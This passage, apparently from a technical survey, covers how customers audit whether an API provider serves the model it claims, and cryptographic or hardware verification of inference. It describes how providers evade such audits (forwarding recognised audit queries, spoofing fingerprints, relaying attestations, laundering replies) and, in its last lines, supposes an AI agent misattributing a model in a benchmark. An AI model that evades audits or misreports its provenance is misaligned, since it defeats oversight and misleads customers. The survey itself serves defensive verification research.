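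The team then tested 26 apparently honest services offering two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B. No service's false-alarm rate was above 6.9%. An audit of 200 requests cost less than 16 US cents in API charges, plus two to eight minutes on a graphics processor. This table gives the power for substitutes posing as Qwen3.8-27B, with 200 requests, the provider's usual settings and replies of up to 400 tokens:

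| Substitute | ρ = 5% | ρ = 10% | ρ = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from an outside provider | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The last two rows are for the same substitute model, the previous release of the claimed one. Only the service that ran it was different, yet the power at ρ = 10% fell from 69% to zero, and doubling the number of requests didn't help. So an auditor can't infer a method's power from the substitute's name alone.

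API-TAIL also requires the auditor to anticipate every legitimate setting. When Mei and colleagues left repetition penalties out of the calibration, the test flagged the model developer's own service 27% of the time on short replies. Another service, which discloses that it adds hidden instructions, failed 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with longer ones.

### Asking for random numbers

Two other recent methods rely on language models being bad at choosing at random, and neither needs the model's weights. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang and colleagues propose IRIS, which prompts a model for random digits, coin tosses or short sequences of them. A classifier then estimates which model wrote each reply from 179 features, such as how often each digit appears and how long the runs are.

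To detect partial routing, IRIS counts "tells", replies that are unusual for the claimed model. The share of tells also gives an estimate of ρ:

ρ = (*f* − *a*) / (*q* − *a*)

Here *f* is the share of tells in the audit, *a* is the claimed model's usual share, and *q* is the substitute's. If the claimed model produces tells 2% of the time, the substitute 62% and the service 20%, then ρ is 18/60, or 30%. An auditor who doesn't know the substitute can set *q* to its maximum of 1, which gives a lower limit for ρ of about 18%.

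Unlike most methods, IRIS sets the number of queries in advance, using a small trial on known models. In tests with pairs of 17 commercial models, the typical pair needed about 8 queries at ρ = 40%, 16 at 20%, 32 at 10% and 64 at 5%, so the number grew as 1/ρ. However, these figures measure how well IRIS ranks diluted services above honest ones. In the main audit, which fixes *a* in advance, the number of queries grows faster, as 1/ρ². A test that fixed the false-alarm rate in advance stayed close to 1/ρ growth, provided it had enough reference replies for calibration.

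*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses simpler statistics in a method called distributional fingerprint auditing (DFA). The auditor asks the service five multiple-choice questions, two in Chinese and three in English, 50 times each. The auditor then compares the answer counts with 1,000 stored replies to each question from a trusted source.

Suppose the claimed model picked "7" in 900 of its 1,000 replies, and the service picked it in 35 of 50. Pearson's chi-squared test adds up (observed − expected)² / expected over all the counts and gives about 19.5 here. A difference that large would arise by chance about once in 100,000 audits. DFA then combines the *p*-values from the five questions using a formula that gives great weight to very small ones:

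*T* = average of tan(π × (½ − *pᵢ*))

If one question has a *p*-value of 0.0001, the lowest DFA allows, and the other four provide no evidence, with *p*-values of 0.5, the combined *p*-value is 0.0005, so strong evidence from one question is enough.

| | IRIS | DFA |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the service | Set by a trial; 80 in the main test of partial routing | 250 |
| Models tested | 17 commercial and open | 16 commercial and open |
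| Complete swaps | Named the right model 98% of the time with 32 replies | Gave a mean *p*-value below 0.005 for all 240 pairs |
| Partial routing | 85% power at ρ = 30%, with 1.7% false alarms | Reports estimates of ρ, not power |
| Typical error in ρ | About 4 percentage points | About 6 points when ρ is 50% |

The figures aren't directly comparable. IRIS's 85% covers only 218 of the 272 pairs, because Zhang and colleagues left out those that their trial had found hard to separate, many of them pairs of closely related models. Both teams also tested partial routing mainly on mixtures they had made from known models' replies, so the results don't show how accurately either method would measure ρ on a dishonest gateway.

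DFA is cheap because the replies are short. Miao and colleagues estimate that an audit costs 0.3 to 4.8 US cents for the four models they priced, plus a one-time 6 to 96 cents to collect the stored replies. IRIS is more useful to an auditor who wants to know beforehand whether a given ρ can be detected at a reasonable cost.

### Honest services that fail

When Zhang and colleagues used IRIS to compare providers of the same open model, it found a difference in 14 of 15 pairs. They attribute the differences to compression and to the software that runs the model. Miao and colleagues kept four models but changed their settings. When they gave DeepSeek Flash mild instructions, such as to answer directly or in lower case, DFA rejected it in at least 99% of audits. A rejection therefore shows that a service behaves differently from the reference, but not why.

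More data can make false accusations more likely. *CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied services for programming agents. Providers of these services often change the hidden instructions or switch step-by-step reasoning on and off. The paper tested six published methods on honest services running Qwen3.5-27B in nine permitted configurations, and every method made false accusations in at least one configuration. IRIS and Model Equality Testing rejected every service that had switched reasoning off.

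Lu and colleagues then compared honest services with the default configuration alone, using their own evidence. When they quadrupled the data, the average false-alarm rate rose from 24% to 37%, because a model writes differently with reasoning switched off and a larger sample makes that difference easier to detect. Extra queries reduce errors due to chance, but not errors due to a wrong assumption about what an honest service looks like.

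CertClaim starts with a list of permitted configurations and flags the provider only if no single one fits all the evidence. It therefore rejects a service whose style fits one configuration but whose word choices fit only another. In all 18 test settings, CertClaim kept false alarms within its limit, and it caught 97% of substitutes on average at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Most of the substitutes it missed were blends of the model Devstral with its own predecessor.

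The list of permitted changes to a model is partly a commercial matter. Lu and colleagues count switching off reasoning as permitted, but a customer who chose a model for its reasoning would feel cheated. A provider and its customers would need to agree on the list before an audit could settle a dispute.

### Sending the audit to the genuine model

All these methods assume that the provider treats audit questions like any others. In selective forwarding, the provider tries to recognise audit questions and send them to the genuine model, while the substitute answers everyone else. This has the same structure as the mafia fraud, with the auditor as the jeweller and the genuine model as the diner's card.

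Suppose a reseller uses a substitute for all ordinary requests but recognises 90% of audit questions and forwards them to the genuine model. The auditor then sees ρ = 0.1, although its value for customers is 1. In the "yes" or "no" example, a swap that should take four queries to detect now takes 250. If the reseller recognises every audit question, no number of queries will reveal the swap.

The tests that use the fewest questions are often the easiest for a provider to recognise. LLMmap uses eight fixed questions, and DFA sends each of its five questions 50 times. Few ordinary customers ask for a random choice 50 times in a row. Miao and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and leave it for future work, though their way of combining *p*-values helps if the provider recognises only some of the questions.

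Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, measured how well a simple form of selective forwarding works. They trained a small program on earlier audit questions and sent any prompt it flagged to the stronger model. For two of three model families, the share of LLMmap audits passed rose from about 5% to 70%. Against two tests that use ordinary chat prompts, the same method raised the pass rate by less than seven percentage points, and sometimes not at all.

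### Training a weak model to pass

Selective forwarding requires access to the genuine model during every audit. Zhang, Li and Wang also studied fingerprint spoofing, in which the provider trains a weak model to imitate a strong one's style and then uses the weak model to answer the audit directly. They call their method GhostPrint.

They proved three results about when spoofing can work. A small model with a limited amount of extra training cannot match a larger one on every input. It can come close if the audit questions are similar, because it only needs to imitate the larger model on those. It can even become indistinguishable to the auditor if the auditor's classifier uses few enough features of the reply. The proofs deal with a single layer of calculation inside a model, so they show why spoofing is plausible but not how often it will succeed.

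In the experiments, a model passed if the test accepted it as the stronger model. The table shows the pass rates before and after training:

| Weak model and its target | LLMmap | Classifier trained on chat replies | Model Equality Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B posing as 7B | 12% → 95% | 7% → 59% | 7% → 23% |
| Qwen2 1.5B posing as 7B | 4% → 76% | 7% → 71% | 33% → 40% |
| Phi-3 mini posing as medium | 6% → 80% | 29% → 64% | 43% → 60% |

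The genuine strong models passed LLMmap between 81% and 92% of the time, so LLMmap could barely distinguish the imitations from them. Model Equality Testing did better. Its pass rates are all multiples of one-thirtieth, which suggests 30 trials each, so the rise from 33% to 40% may be only two more passes. It also passed many weak models that had no special training, evidently because it was given too few replies.

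Imitating a model from another family was harder in some tests. A small Gemma model imitating Qwen2 7B never passed LLMmap, but it passed the chat classifier 95% of the time. Zhang, Li and Wang tested only small models that are now several years old.

### Making an audit harder to cheat

The obvious defence against selective forwarding is to ask questions that look like ordinary traffic. API-TAIL uses real chat conversations, programming tasks and mathematics problems, and asks each only once. In principle, a customer could also apply the test to replies already received in normal use. The provider could not have recognised these as part of an audit, but the customer would have to recalibrate the test for those prompts.

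CertClaim tests a service with realistic programming jobs, sent through a standard agent program, and with separate probe questions, which often matter more. Lu and colleagues measured how reliably each kind of evidence ranked the hardest-to-detect substitute as more suspicious than an honest service, where guessing would score 50%. When the service claimed to run Qwen3.5-27B, the programming jobs alone scored 55%, while one set of probes scored about 100%. A provider that learned to recognise the probes would therefore remove much of the evidence.

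Keeping the questions secret gives only limited protection. Zhang, Li and Wang argue that a credible audit has to publish its method, and GhostPrint's models passed on new questions of the same kind as those in their training. A larger set of near-identical questions would therefore add little. Their theory suggests that auditors should vary the kinds of question and examine more features of the replies. Changing to a new test also helps for a while, but when the team trained models against three tests in turn, the models kept most of their success on the earlier ones.

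Repeated audits can catch a provider that behaves well at first and switches models later, but they also make a false alarm more likely. An honest provider that faces 20 independent audits, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, has a 64% chance of failing at least one. *SLICE* (2026) deals with this by keeping a running range of plausible values for ρ, which the auditor can check after every reply without increasing the overall risk of a false alarm. Its demonstration used two of IRIS's random-number prompts, so a provider might still recognise the questions.

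Ability tests are a useful check on GhostPrint, because the training changed the weak models' style but hardly improved their skill. The disguised Gemma 2B scored 38% on a general-knowledge test, about the same as before training, while the 7B model it imitated scored 59%. About 35 questions of similar difficulty would detect a complete swap 80% of the time, with a 5% false-alarm rate. The questions would have to be new, since a provider could recognise published ones and forward them to the real model. If the provider used the imitation for only one request in ten, the auditor would need roughly 3,500 questions.

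## Attestation and verifiable inference

GhostPrint's weak models could pass an audit because the auditor saw only their replies. An examiner who can check the computation behind a reply doesn't have to infer the model from its style. The most direct way to check is to run the model on a machine the examiner controls. If the provider runs it, the examiner can rely on a signed report from secure hardware, repeat some of the computation, or ask for a mathematical proof that it was done correctly.

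### Scoring without an internet connection

In the AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize, a contest on the competition site Kaggle, teams submit a program together with its model, and Kaggle runs it on unpublished problems without internet access. The program cannot send questions out, so whatever solves the problems is in the submission. In the final test of the first round, in 2024, the winning team, Numina, solved 29 of 50 problems.

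Offline scoring also rules out selective forwarding, and the organisers don't have to trust anyone's logs. If a team credited its result to a small model, they would still have to search the submission for a larger one.

Companies that sell access to closed models rarely agree to hand them over. Anyone who copied the weights could run the model without paying and train away its safeguards. Testing the model on the company's own machines avoids that risk, but the company could keep a copy of the questions.

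An offline score also applies only to the files that the examiner ran. Pogorelec (2026) points out in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that an outside evaluator can't confirm that the company serves customers the same model. A first step is to publish a hash of the weights, a short value that anyone can calculate from the files and that changes if even one bit does. Customers then need a way to learn the hash of the model that answers them.

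### Reports from secure hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected part of a computer whose memory the machine's owner can't read or alter. An attestation is a statement, signed by the hardware, of which program the TEE has loaded. Cai and colleagues describe how to build a language-model API on this basis:

1. As the machine starts, the processor measures the core of the operating system, which means calculating a hash of it.
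2. A start-up program, which the measurement covers, checks the rest of the disk, including the program that will run the model.
3. That program checks that the weights have the hash registered for the model's name.
4. The program creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one inside the TEE.
5. The processor signs a report that contains the measurement and identifies the public key.
6. The customer checks the signature, compares the measurement with that of the published program, and uses the public key to open an encrypted connection.

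Most of the model's arithmetic happens on a graphics processor (GPU), which needs its own TEE and an encrypted link to the main processor.

Customers need the program's source code to interpret the measurement, but the weights can stay private. Anyone can calculate the hash of an open model, but for a closed one, the hash shows only that the service uses the same weights every time. If an evaluator records the hash of the model it tested offline, customers can check that the service still uses that model, which the offline test alone can't show.

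Cai and colleagues measured the cost by running Llama 3 8B on one Nvidia H100 GPU with and without a TEE:

| | Without TEE | With TEE | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the first token, 1 request | 65 ms | 71 ms | 9% longer |
| Wait for the first token, 64 requests at once | 68 ms | 79 ms | 16% longer |
| Tokens per second, 1 request | 117 | 99 | 15% fewer |
| Tokens per second, 64 requests at once | 971 | 943 | 3% fewer |

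Commercial services handle many requests at once and charge by the token, so the 3% loss matters most to them. But it was measured on a small model running on one GPU. Running a large model across several GPUs also requires protecting the data that passes between them, so the loss may be different.

With attestation, customers trust the hardware instead of the provider. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that customers must rely on the chip maker's keys and firmware, and that the method works only on certain processors. It isn't available on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips, which also run language models.

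### The cuckoo attack

An attestation is an answer to a challenge, so an attacker can relay it, as Bryan Parno described in 2008. Suppose malware has taken over a computer that contains a security chip, and the owner requests a report from the chip on which programs the computer has loaded. The malware can't forge the chip's signature, but it can forward the request to a genuine chip in another machine, which the attacker controls, and return that chip's signed report, which shows nothing wrong. Parno called this a cuckoo attack because the attacker's chip takes the place of the owner's, like a cuckoo's egg in another bird's nest.

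A dishonest reseller could do the same with an API:

1. The customer sends a nonce and asks for an attestation.
2. The reseller forwards the request to a genuine server running the advertised model.
3. The server signs a report containing the nonce, and the reseller passes it back.
4. The customer sends questions, and the reseller answers them with a cheap model.

The signature is valid and the nonce shows that the report is new, but the customer wrongly assumes that the machine described in the report is the one answering the questions.

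The remedy is to bind the report to the connection, as channel binding does for logins. If the report identifies a public key whose private half never leaves the TEE, the customer can set up the encrypted connection with that key. The reseller can still pass the encrypted messages along, but can't read the questions or replace the answers.

Binding to a connection doesn't help someone who needs to know about a particular machine, such as the owner of an infected laptop who is about to type a password into it. Parno suggested that manufacturers print a code on the computer's case that identifies the chip's key. The owner could scan the code with a phone and check that the signature came from the chip inside.

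Attestation's resistance to relays depends on what the report binds. *TEE Anchor* (2026) discusses a relay against attested TLS, which combines attestation with the protocol that encrypts web connections. The attacker connects to the genuine server, collects the session data that its report covers, and reuses that data in a separate connection to the customer. Designs that bind only a nonce are weak against this attack. Stronger designs bind the server's certificate, so the attacker also needs a private key that should never have left the TEE.

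*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) argues that a valid server identity and a valid attestation are insufficient if they belong to different endpoints. Earlier work had shown that an attacker who steals reusable credentials can relay or substitute attestations in some designs. The paper's system, TLSLatch, adds session attestation to existing services without changing their programs or certificates.

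Someone with physical access to secure hardware may be able to extract its keys, so *TEE Anchor* also has a trusted organisation vouch that the machine belongs to it.

### Repeating the calculation

A checker who has a copy of the model can run the same prompt again instead of relying on special hardware. But honest runs don't match exactly. Computers round as they calculate, so the order of additions affects the result. On a machine that kept only three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 would give 1000, but 1000 + (4 + 4) would give 1010. *LLM-42* (2026) traces much of the variation in language models' output to this effect. If rounding changes one token, all the later ones may change too.

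TOPLOC, a method from 2025, allows for these differences. With each reply, the provider sends a compact record of some of the model's internal values. For Llama 3.1 8B, the record takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, while the full set of values it summarises would take 262 kilobytes. The checker runs the prompt and the finished reply through the model in one pass, which is quicker than generating the reply again token by token, and tests whether the resulting values are close enough to those in the record. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, calls this an approximate, statistical check.

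A provider might write the reply with a cheaper model, then run the model it claims to use over the finished text to obtain that model's internal values. Song calls this laundering. A record of internal values doesn't expose it, because the values do come from the claimed model processing that text. The checker also has to test whether the claimed model would have produced those words.

*DiFR* (2025) does this by replaying the reply with the same random numbers that the provider used. Suppose a model answers a question with "yes" 90% of the time, and the provider and the checker agree to say "yes" whenever a shared random number between 0 and 1 is below the model's probability. If rounding makes the provider's figure 0.9000 and the checker's 0.9001, they disagree about once in 10,000 replies. A substitute model that says "yes" 40% of the time disagrees whenever the random number falls between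 0.4 and 0.9, which is half the time.

The shared numbers remove most of the chance variation that makes output tests slow. If the provider diverts one request in a hundred to that substitute, a tester needs about 320 replies, instead of 22,600, for an 80% chance of finding a disagreement. A test of 320 replies from an honest provider would find one only 3% of the time.

*DiFR* doesn't test the method on speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts text for the large one to accept or reject. It suggests that the general approach should still work, but each version of speculative decoding would need slightly different checks.

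*IMMACULATE* (2026) measures how much numerical noise would be needed to explain a provider's results. A model scores over 100,000 possible tokens at each step, and the provider records only which ones scored highest, typically about 20. The checker recalculates the scores and finds the smallest change that would make the provider's list correct. Suppose the provider records only the top token, and the checker's scores for three tokens are 5.00, 4.99 and 3.00. If the provider recorded the second token, a change of 0.01 would explain it, and rounding could easily cause that. Recording the third would require a change of 2.00. The checker looks at the whole distribution of these changes, so an honest provider doesn't fail because of one near-tie.

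A provider can also remove the noise at its source. *LLM-42* describes a system that writes text at normal speed, replays it with the sums in a fixed order, and releases only the tokens that match. After a mismatch, it resumes from the last correct token.

Song points out that methods such as TOPLOC and *DiFR* need the weights, the full prompt and the random seed, and that an ordinary customer of a closed model has only part of the prompt. These methods suit open models, or an auditor whom the maker trusts with the weights.

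### Spot checks

A provider can let a checker examine a calculation without sending all of it. The provider arranges the intermediate values in a Merkle tree, which combines the hashes of many values, pair by pair, into one short hash. Once the provider has published that hash, it can't change the values, but it can reveal any one of them with a small proof that the value was in the original tree. The checker picks values at random and recalculates them.

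If a share σ of the calculation is wrong and the checker tests *k* random pieces, the chance of finding an error is

1 − (1 − σ)^*k*

A verifier who checks 20 randomly chosen pieces of a calculation will miss the fraud about one time in a million if half the pieces are wrong, but 82% of the time if only 1% are wrong.

This takes very little compute. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that committing to a whole run took 5.8 milliseconds and checking it took about 12. The evidence was roughly 3.4 megabytes because it included the weights the checker needed. The Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems has presented a similar commit-and-audit protocol, CommitLLM, which doesn't require the provider to change how it normally runs an open model.

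### Proving the whole calculation

A cryptographic proof can cover every step of inference. The provider commits to the weights in advance, then proves that those weights turn the prompt into the reply. A zero-knowledge proof, like those in the Fiat-Shamir protocol, does this without revealing the weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes two frauds that such proofs would expose: a routing service secretly swapping the model, and an attacker tampering with the reply.

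These proofs used to be practical only for small models. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of a model separately and uses hashes to tie each layer's output to the next one's input. The proofs take only about 6.9 kilobytes a layer for models that represent each token with at most 768 numbers, but Llama 3.1 8B uses 4,096.

Two systems published in November 2026 handle much larger models. The table sets them beside zkLLM, from 2024:

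| System | What it proved | Time to make the proof | Size | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | A run of Llama 2 7B | 388 s | 0.18 MB | 2.4 s |
| FlashProve (Anthropic and others) | 1,024 tokens, Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | About 9 s each, in batches of 24 | 18.8 MB | 17 s |
| Sable (Solberg) | 4,096 tokens, Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 s | 141 MB | 19 s |

FlashProve and Sable each used one GPU to make the proof, but the GPUs were of different types. Llama 4 Maverick uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for each token, so its inference is easier to prove than you would expect from its size.

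Making the proof still takes far more computation than writing the reply. Pogorelec gives FlashProve's overhead as about 72 times the normal computation per GPU, and 94 times at the heaviest load tested. Solberg reports 41 to 50 times for Sable, measured against Sable's own serving software, which comes to 6.4 US cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. With overheads this high, a provider could prove an occasional reply that a customer had picked at random, but could hardly prove every one.

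FlashProve hides the weights. Its commitment takes 39 minutes to prepare and covers about 16 million requests, after which the provider needs a new one. Sable isn't zero-knowledge, and about 19,000 of its proofs would reveal the weights. Solberg therefore recommends Sable for open models and for auditors who can handle large files.

The checking software could also contain mistakes. Anthropic's team used Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to prove that FlashProve's protocol is sound and to write a slow reference checker. On every test proof, the reference checker agreed with the faster one meant for daily use. The team warns that the paper, the Lean version and the working code may not correspond exactly.

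### Exact arithmetic or tolerance

FlashProve and Sable deal with rounding by replacing the model with a version that calculates in whole numbers, so every run gives the same result. The replacement differs slightly from the original. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B chooses the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a standard text, and scores 81.8% on a general-knowledge test where the original scores 83.2%. Solberg reports that FlashProve's version differs from its original at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another.

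Song objects that the whole-number model isn't the one the provider runs. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, the two versions may choose different tokens, and an honest provider then can't give a valid proof. Solberg's answer is to serve the whole-number version itself. Software written for this purpose produced text as fast as a common compressed version of the model when handling one request, and 79% as fast when handling 32.

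FlashProve-Next, Song's alternative, keeps the provider's normal arithmetic and accepts results within a calculated margin of rounding error. In tests on five models, it rejected none of 1.85 million honestly computed blocks of the main calculation. It checks random samples to reduce the computation needed for a proof. By default, it guarantees catching a provider only if at least half of the computation in a category, or half of the tokens, breaks the rules. Lowering that threshold to a tenth requires 2,073 samples instead of 315 and about 6.6 times as much computation for the proof.

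The margin also leaves room for a provider to save money by skipping the parts of a long prompt that least influence the reply, since the results might differ by no more than they do from normal rounding. Song estimates that ideal choices of what to skip could save 12–15% of the computing at about 4,000 tokens and 34–55% at 16,000 to 32,000. FlashProve-Next is also less mature than the other two systems. Its fullest published test used a model with 0.6 billion parameters and took 450 seconds, and Song lists part of the argument that it keeps the weights secret as unfinished.

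### What a valid proof leaves open

Attestation identifies a program, but that program may call another model. A router like Fugu's could run inside a TEE, and the hardware would correctly attest to the router even though GPT-5.5 wrote the answer. The customer has to read the program's source code and either confirm that it makes no outside calls or demand an attestation from each model it uses. Song describes similar limits for FlashProve-Next, which doesn't guarantee that what outside tools return is true. Text from other models, such as a summary of the main model's reasoning, needs its own commitment.

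The answer may also have been in the input. A relayer can get the solution from an expert, put it in a weak model's prompt with an instruction to repeat it, and give a valid proof that the weak model produced the reply. Similarly, a proof that GPT-4.5 wrote its forecasts on ForecastBench would be correct, although most of them repeated market prices from the prompt.

An examiner can prevent this by setting the whole input or by reading it. That is harder when a proof system hides part of the input, as FlashProve-Next does to protect providers' confidential instructions. It is harder still with an agent, because every web page or tool result it reads becomes part of its next input. A proof for each step would show that the named model wrote each command, but the examiner would still have to check the pages and results the agent received.

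Some proofs cover only part of the reply. According to Solberg, FlashProve by default checks one token, the most likely continuation of the text before it. An optional mode checks every token, but less strictly, and it accepts a truncated reply as complete. Sable covers every token and the rule for stopping.

Random sampling has a similar gap, which matters in a multiple-choice test because one token can decide the mark. Suppose a provider changes only the answer letter in a reply of 200 tokens. Checking 105 tokens at random, with repeats allowed, would miss the letter about 59% of the time. A provider that can discard a failed proof and make another will soon get one that passes.

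A proof also doesn't show who ran the model. Song claims that with FlashProve-Next, the provider holds a record of a correct calculation, whichever machine carried it out. Who ran the model doesn't matter to a customer who only wants replies from the advertised model.

Verifiable inference can prove which model answered the questions, but not who trained it. This matters when the examiner wants to credit the company that submits the model. A company could rename somebody else's open model, commit to its weights and prove that every reply came from them. Kimi K2.5 could have done the same with the official Qwen model that it submitted in PostTrainBench.
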